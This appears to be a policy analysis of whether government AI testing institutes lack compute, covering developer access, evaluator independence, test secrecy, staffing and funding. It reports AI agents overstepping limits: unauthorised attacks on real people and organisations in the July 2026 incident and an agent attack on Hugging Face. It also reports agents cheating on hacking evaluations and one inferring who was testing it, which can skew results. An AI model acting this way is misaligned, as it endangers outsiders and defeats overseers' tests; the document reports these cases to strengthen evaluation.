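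In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. This is good evidence that developers cooperate, but NIST has announced results for only a few of the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they were.

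The agreements allow for classified tests, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead only in unclassified evaluations. Another agency may therefore lead the classified tests and supply the machines.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI soon agreed to do the same. Anthropic's evaluators are to have access similar to an employee's, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

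An evaluator working inside an AI developer can watch a frontier training run. A public machine can't provide that access, and Isambard-AI is far too small to repeat the run.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator shows how hard it is to arrange independence. It named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since the two became partners in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profits that would bring their own funding, which would avoid part of this problem.

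The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who controls the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence the month before. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

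Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but would remove confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose any major removals.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

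The White House accord of 29 September also commits six companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it has no rules for how the reviews should work. Neither the accord nor the two pledges seems to give a government institute a place inside a company, and the evaluators named so far are private firms and non-profits. An institute could benefit indirectly if these evaluators publish enough about training for it to choose better tests.

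### Can a tester depend on a developer and stay independent?

Evaluators work with "a lopsided power dynamic", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) puts it. Because the developer owns the machines, it decides which version the testers get and for how long, and it can watch them work and ration or withdraw their access. An institute that hopes to test the developer's next model therefore has a reason to avoid tests and conclusions that the developer would dislike. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

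Control over access can distort a result even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a developer allows an institute 200 million tokens a day for two weeks, or 2.8 billion in total. Ten attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks described earlier would leave

2.8 billion tokens ÷ 780 attempts = 3.6 million tokens per attempt

UK AISI allows 50 million tokens, and its average attempt probably uses about 8 million. Without refusing any requests, the developer would have forced the institute to drop more than half the attempts, which makes the result less certain, or end many of them early, which makes the model look weaker.

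A contract can prevent this by fixing the model version, the number of days and the tokens per day. OpenAI has said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. But contracts can also favour the developer. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Readers may need information that a developer considers a trade secret in order to judge the risk.

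A law is stronger than a contract because it also covers developers that refuse to sign. The European Commission can order access, set a minimum speed and fine a developer that does not comply. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no such power and would need legislation to get it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute aims to contribute expertise to industry-wide standards and does not seek to mandate requirements.

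### Keeping the tests secret

An institute can run the virtual computers for a hacking test on its own systems, as UK AISI does, but every command the model writes and every output it reads still passes through the developer's machine. A developer that keeps records of these can reconstruct most of the test. If it then trains its next model on similar tasks, even by accident, the institute can no longer tell whether a better score reflects greater ability or familiarity with the tasks.

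A developer can promise not to keep records, but testers would find that hard to check. Some technical methods are meant to make the promise unnecessary. In one, the test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its weights and the institute loads its questions, both in encrypted form. The hardware proves to both sides which program is running, and only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out.

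CAISI has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined on methods of this general kind. According to NIST's *Announcement* (27 March 2026), the methods are meant to protect both the model and the test questions, and the partners plan to build on OpenMined's program PySyft.

NIST has not announced a finished service for testing frontier models. Agent tests would be especially difficult because the enclave would have to contain the virtual network as well as the model, or the model's commands would pass outside it. Testers also want to read the full record of an attempt, because a score alone doesn't show how a model succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. These methods protect the test questions, but testers still need the developer to agree to load its model into the enclave.

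### Seventeen days without new models

The best evidence on the withdrawal of access comes from September 2026, and it shows that the decision may not be the developer's. After the launch of Mythos 5.1, the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

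Access returned 17 days after that report, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. But in the speech quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to "retain access".

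It was at least the second time that year that the US government had restricted a model. In June it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to them, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). The government lifted the controls by the end of the month.

No contract between UK AISI and a developer could have prevented this, because a developer has to obey its own government. The EU's legal powers might not have prevented it either. The Commission could fine an American company for withholding a model, but the company would then have to choose which government to obey.

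Seventeen days is long enough to lose an entire two-week test. Working with several developers gave the institute some protection. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Once a developer releases a model publicly, an institute can also buy ordinary API access, though without the reduced safeguards. This option wasn't available for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners.

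The published record does not suggest that dependence has silenced UK AISI. On 28 September, while the reported White House request was in force, the institute said that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It had also publicly named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of a serious incident in August.

However, readers can't tell from published reports what an institute chose to leave out, and evaluators elsewhere have described pressure over what they publish. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged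 that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### What public machines can replace

To run a closed model on a public machine, an institute has to persuade or order the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. Developers have good reason to refuse, because someone could steal that copy.

Hurel and colleagues list model theft as the first of seven kinds of risk from outside access. The others include stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after a test has ended. Their framework covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government regulators, and Google supported the project, so it is only an indirect guide to a public institute's needs. But the risk of theft depends on the machine and its users, whether they work for a government or a private evaluator.

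The size of the weights gives some protection. A copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a closed model of that size in about three hours. Testers need far less capacity to receive the model's answers. Sixteen attempts running at once, each producing 100 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, send out 6,400 bytes a second. If the connection allowed no more than that, copying the weights would take

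1.4 trillion bytes ÷ 6,400 bytes per second ≈ 219 million seconds, or about 7 years

A machine built only for tests could enforce such a limit. The limit would be much harder to enforce on Isambard-AI, because university researchers move large amounts of data in and out. The machine's security design also covered only the lowest government classification, so a developer could reasonably refuse to put its best model there. Limiting the connection would be only one of several necessary defences, because a thief could steal the chips' storage or bribe a member of staff.

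Public machines solve most of the access problem for open-weight models. Anyone can copy the weights, so an institute that holds a copy adds no risk of theft. The developer can't see, slow or stop tests run on those machines. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026, and needed no agreement with the company.

Running the hacking tasks on a model the size of Kimi K3 would take roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. At the $1.40 to $1.70 per GPU-hour estimated for Isambard-AI, this would cost $22,000 to $27,000, compared with $46,800 through an API at the lower price used earlier. The saving is too small to justify building a supercomputer. The stronger reason to build one is that an institute can control the test and can retrain the model or study its weights without asking anyone for permission.

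An institute with only public machines would still learn about new dangers late, because it would have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability to the closed ones. If open-weight models trail closed ones by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured for hacking, that wait would be far longer than the 17 days the institute lost in autumn 2026.

Public machines are also valuable for independent research. If an institute borrows compute from a developer, the developer can influence which experiments take place, even when the results are sound. A company might support a study of data poisoning but not one suggesting that its main product should be withdrawn. A public allocation avoids this problem. Donated time on other machines, such as Nvidia's gift to British researchers, could also avoid it if the donor has no say over the projects.

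### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's experience shows that running a test environment takes much more than chips. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that agents had gone beyond their task and taken harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

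The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents did not break out of the test environment. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

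Other weaknesses made the incident more likely or harder to notice. Errors in some of the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. Nobody had explicitly told it to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so it found the activity through its general security monitoring.

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor in real time, and review how it designs tests. It was able to resume most evaluations about nine weeks after the incident, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security,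 but some of the work was unfinished.

The institute's own security therefore interrupted the most dangerous hacking tests for longer than the White House did. The two interruptions are not directly comparable, because the security pause affected one kind of test on all models, while the White House's request concerned all tests of a few new models.

Real-time monitoring needs some extra compute if a second model does it. Suppose an attempt uses its full 50 million tokens and a twentieth of them are new text. Reading that text once at $5 per million tokens adds $12.50 to the cost of the attempt, which is itself as much as $60. An institute that can afford the test can also afford this addition. It is harder to find people who can build the system, decide what should trigger an alarm and respond immediately when it does.

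Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly advises anyone who tests hacking agents to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it passwords that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also advises testers not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

An agent may be able to work out who is testing it even in a well-sealed environment. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's surroundings. The agent still worked out the institute's name and identified one of the human operators. A model that knows who is testing it may behave better than usual, which would make the test result less reliable.

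The incident is a poor argument for leaving these tests to the developers, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic also reached real outside systems during the companies' own tests. Using a public supercomputer would not have prevented it, because the fault lay in the test environment, which an institute has to secure wherever the model runs. If the institute runs an open-weight model on a public machine, it also has to secure that machine, and it can't ask a developer to cut off a model that misbehaves.

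### Up to £200 million in model credits

OpenAI and Anthropic offered credits in October 2026 to support the government's biosecurity plans, chiefly the AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the government has committed £100 million. Eastern Eye lists UK AISI's additional £120 million separately, and the published details don't assign any of the credits to the institute.

The institute might still benefit, because its chemical and biological risks team could run joint tests with the lab. But the government has not yet explained the lab's remit or its relationship with UK AISI, and credits the companies gave for biosecurity may not be valid for hacking tests.

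The £200 million, about $267 million at the exchange rate used earlier, is a large sum for a public testing body. It would pay for the full set of 78 hacking tasks about 5,700 times at $46,800 per run, or for more than 500 tests with week-long tasks at $500,000 each. Tests of biological knowledge often cost much less, because many consist of questions that a model answers in one reply. The lab therefore probably wants most of the credits for research, such as searching for treatments or analysing biological data, rather than for checking the donors' models.

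The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The same amount in cash would rent about 89 million GPU-hours at $3 each, nearly two years of Isambard-AI's full capacity. The lab could use that time to run open-weight models, train its own or fine-tune a model in secret. It can't do any of this with the credits, unless the donors allow fine-tuning through their services. The £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for the Alignment Project is much smaller but more flexible, because researchers can use it to rent chips.

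The offer also benefits the companies. They probably value the credits at their normal prices, but supplying the tokens costs them less. The lab's scientists will build their methods around the two companies' models and may keep paying for them when the credits run out. Depending on the terms, the companies could also learn how government scientists use AI in biology. The published accounts don't give an expiry date or cover what happens if either company withdraws a model.

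If UK AISI got some of the credits, it could run longer tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without using its budget, but it would have to accept a gift from the companies it examines. The present arrangement, in which the donors' credits go to a different body and the institute gets public money, is better for its independence. If it used part of the £120 million to pay for tokens, a developer could not reduce the institute's testing by cutting a donation, though the developer could still refuse to supply the model.

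## Whether compute is the main shortage

More compute would improve some of the tests that government institutes run, but it is not what they lack most now. CAISI lacks staff and influence over decisions more than it lacks compute. UK AISI has more people and money, but it can't test the newest closed models before release unless the developers, and sometimes the US government, allow it. Compute could become the main limit within a few years, because tests are getting longer and open-weight models are getting larger.

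The argument for giving the institutes more compute has four premises:

1. Test results depend on how much compute the testers use.
2. The institutes have less compute than their work requires.
3. They have the staff, access and time to turn more compute into better tests.
4. Better results would change what governments or developers do.

If any of these is false, extra chips won't lead to better decisions. Even if all four are true, compute is the main shortage only if money spent on it achieves more than the same money spent on something else, such as staff.

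### Evidence that the institutes need more compute

Results clearly depend on compute in hacking tests, where models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers could underestimate models if they relied on lower-budget tests, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Compute has a much weaker effect on results in some other subjects, such as medical conversations.

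It is less certain that the institutes are short of compute. CAISI's estimated compute budget would cover hacking tests at today's token limits but not many week-long tasks, and the same is probably true of the EU AI Office. UK AISI's known projects used the equivalent of only a few hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity. The clearest sign of a shortage is in research, where a limited compute budget cut short the training of the protein models. None of the three bodies seems to have publicly reported cancelling a test for lack of chips, though they would have little reason to publicize it.

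### Recruitment and pay

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed CAISI's trouble hiring at a House hearing in July 2026. According to FedScoop, he said it is hard to recruit people to government, and even harder to recruit testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said that this and the testing itself required resources. His testimony supports a larger budget, but he did not single out compute.

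NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advertisement for a research scientist at CAISI, listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure is the cap on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs often get twice the federal cap at AI companies, and that senior researchers get at least five times the cap. With a cap of $195,200, those salaries would be about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers.

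Special rules let NIST pay some senior specialists more, and IFP argues that CAISI will have to use them for senior researchers and team leaders. NIST can also hire people without rating and ranking every applicant. It used this power to advertise a CAISI research post, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". But this wording is standard in such notices, so it is weak evidence that CAISI in particular lacks candidates.

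Pay limits can't fully explain why CAISI is so small. UK AISI's salaries mostly stop at £145,000 (about $193,000), close to CAISI's upper limit, yet it has grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. American AI companies probably pay more than British ones, which would make hiring harder for CAISI, but the difference in the institutes' budgets must also matter.

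Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. NIST does not seem to publish a headcount for the centre, but IFP's costs for staff, overhead, contracts and compute suggest that a budget of $10 million would employ about 22 people:

$10 million ÷ 1.18 ÷ 1.10 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 22

With $15 million, the centre could employ about 33.

CAISI may be unable to hire even when it finds good candidates. NIST's careers page for the centre, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time", including those for hacking and for chemical and biological risks. NIST gives no reason, but the fiscal year was ending and the next year's funding was unsettled, so a lack of money seems at least as likely as a lack of applicants. UK AISI was still recruiting that summer, with a deadline of 30 August in its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager,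 Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

Turnover among directors may also discourage people from joining CAISI, because someone considering a large pay cut to work there could reasonably worry about how long the job would last. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

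The British government has its own problems with recruitment. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate staff, and slow security checks that can exclude experts from classified work if they have not lived in Britain for long. Hiding applicants' names, which is meant to make recruitment fairer, can make it harder to identify people with rare skills. CAISI is even more restrictive and employs only US citizens.

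### The days before a release

Neither institute seems to publish how many days it usually gets with a model before release, which makes it hard to tell how often time limits a test. The time a test needs is roughly:

setup + (attempts ÷ attempts run at once) × time per attempt + analysis

More compute can shorten only the middle part, running the attempts. If 780 hacking attempts take seven hours each, running 32 at once instead of 16 shortens this part from about 14 days to about 7. But with a closed model, the developer decides how many attempts can run at once. Extra chips also can't speed up a single attempt, which can last nearly six days on a week-long task.

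Setting up tests and analyzing the results depend mainly on staff. IFP points out that testers have to try different software around a model to bring out its full ability. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out, for example, whether it failed because a question was faulty. If an institute has too few people for this, extra compute gives it more results than it can check.

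### Influence over decisions in 2026

According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But the outcome depended mostly on a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. If this account is correct, more thorough testing would probably have made little difference.

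That June, administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies out of public view. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI had apparently not resumed publishing by early November, when the Associated Press reported on it.

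White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said in June that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and worked closely together. In October a White House official gave a reason for moving three of the centre's senior officials. According to CNA, the official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

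This could make the centre's tests more useful. Some results on hacking or weapons are too dangerous to publish, but officials can act on a secret report. In November, the Associated Press described an arrangement in which staff report informally to a White House office. This may also give them a better chance of being heard than they had in June. If the arrangement brought more funding, as its supporters hope, CAISI could hire people as well as rent chips.

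But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether officials followed the evidence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, said the role of government testing was unclear if companies were also setting up internal evaluations or hiring outside evaluators.

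UK AISI can't block a release either, but its results seem to have more effect. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported faults privately. UK AISI also has close links to the government. The institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Giving more compute to UK AISI is therefore more likely to lead to changes than giving it to CAISI as it stands.

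### Doubling a small institute's compute

Suppose an institute has a budget of $10 million a year, including $700,000 for compute, which is about what IFP's proportions imply. Eight of its 22 employees test 16 models a year and have two weeks with each. The government then doubles the compute budget to $1.4 million but provides no more staff, access time or authority.

A team of eight has 80 person-days in two working weeks. If setup, repairs and the final report take half of that, 40 person-days remain for reading the records of the model's attempts. If each person reads four records a day, the team can read 160.

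Before the increase, the institute can spend about $44,000 on compute for each model. At UK AISI's highest cost of $60 a run, this pays for nine attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks, or 702 in total. After the increase, it can afford 18 attempts at each task, or 1,404 in total. If a model fails all nine attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%. If it fails all 18, the upper limit is 15%. The result is more precise, but staff read only 11% of the records instead of 23%, so they are more likely to miss cheating or a fault in the test.

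The institute could instead keep nine attempts and double the token limit to 100 million. In UK AISI's example, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points. But the record of each attempt could be up to twice as long, so staff would have time to read fewer of them.

The table shows what the institute could do if it spent all the extra money on one kind of work.

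| Kind of work | What an extra $700,000 would buy | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | Twice as many attempts, or twice the token limit | Staff time to read the records |
| Week-long tasks | Tests of five models at $1.20 per million tokens, or one at $5 | Time needed to write the tasks and to complete each attempt |
| Fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models | About 15 more full hacking tests of altered models the size of Kimi K3 | Expertise needed to choose training examples |
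| Research on small models | One study the size of the data-poisoning study | Number of researchers available to do it |
| Tests of a model the developer withholds | Nothing | Lack of access |

More compute would help most with week-long tasks, which the institute could hardly afford to run before. But a skilled person would need 20 weeks just to solve 20 such tasks once to check that they work, and writing them would take longer. More compute would barely help with the fine-tuning attacks, because at about $1,100 for a run on Kimi K3, the institute could already afford as many as its staff could design.

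The same $700,000 would pay for almost two more testers. With two more testers, and the same 40 days for setup and reporting, the team could read 240 records per model instead of 160. For an institute whose hacking tests already use large token budgets, reading more records could be more useful than doubling the number of attempts.

But the institute could use compute to save staff time. A second model could read the new text in every record at up to $12.50 per attempt. For 702 attempts, this would cost up to about $8,800 per model, or $140,000 a year for all 16. The staff could then concentrate on the records the second model flagged, though they would still need to check that it had flagged the right ones.

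### When compute could become the limit

If models can take over much of the reading, the number of tests will depend less on staff and more on compute. The cost of the tests is also rising. If it kept tripling every year, which is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the hacking tests on 16 models would cost up to $6.7 million a year in two years. That is more than the entire compute budget of the larger CAISI that IFP proposed, and enough to employ 19 people. The projection is rough because the range comes from older benchmarks rather than agent tests.

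Larger open-weight models need more connected chips for full retraining, and the number almost tripled between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A public machine with enough chips takes years to plan and build, so a government that waits for a clear shortage will act too late.

A shortage of compute can also make hiring harder. Researchers who want to train models are unlikely to join an institute where they can't, which is presumably why UK AISI promised "ample compute" in a job advertisement. This is a good reason to give a growing institute some spare compute, but a weaker one in CAISI's case while its teams are not hiring.

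### What the proposed remedies would fix

Several remedies could provide compute, but they would do very different amounts for the other shortages.

| Remedy | Compute | Staff | Access and time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriations | Yes | Yes, within pay limits | No | Only if a law adds powers |
| Reserved share of public machines | Yes, mainly for open-weight models and research | No | No | No |
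| National laboratory | Yes | Yes, with higher pay | No | No |
| Fees on developers | Yes | Yes | Only if the law requires access | Only if the law adds powers |
| Shared facilities | Yes, if partners use them at different times | Some | No | No |

Larger appropriations are the most flexible option, because an institute can divide the money between people and chips as its needs change. By IFP's proportions, raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $20 million would pay for about 22 more people and $700,000 more in compute. H.R. 9363, the bill that would authorise the $20 million, can't easily authorise more. Transformer reports that a House rule caps the amount at a level set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects this sum would let CAISI do "a little bit more" of its present work.

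The bill would also give CAISI a legal basis, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline or abolish the centre. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the implications for AI policy still unclear.

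A reserved share of a public machine helps with work that needs many connected chips at once. Britain has promised UK AISI such a share, and some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which might improve its access to similar machines. But even very large gifts of compute do not remove the need for money. Despite the companies' pledges to the department's Genesis Mission, its director, Darío Gil, described the programme as "limited by funding", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

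The national laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would do more for recruitment. The government would pay for it and an outside organisation would run it, so it could compete for the researchers that AI companies want. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to establish, which is a long time in AI. The federation also expects researchers to value the freedom to publish, so the laboratory would appeal to them less if the White House restricted its reports as it restricted CAISI's.

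Fees on developers could pay for both staff and compute, and if the government charged for each test, revenue would rise with the number of models. The US Food and Drug Administration already charges drug companies for reviewing new medicines. A compulsory fee would threaten an institute's independence less than donated credits, because a developer could not withdraw it after an unwelcome result. But if testing remained voluntary, a developer could avoid a fee per test by refusing the test, so the government would have to charge every large developer whether or not it accepted testing, or require developers to accept testing.

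Shared facilities would suit small institutes that need a large machine only a few times a year. They would work less well for urgent tests, since every partner would want the machine in the same week if a major open-weight model came out. Sharing test environments and the staff who maintain them might save more than sharing chips, because each institute otherwise has to build its own environments.

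A law could increase an institute's authority without giving it more compute. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and make it responsible for licensing independent auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The auditors would do much of the testing, so CAISI would need compute mainly to check their work. Transformer judged in July that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress as a single bill.
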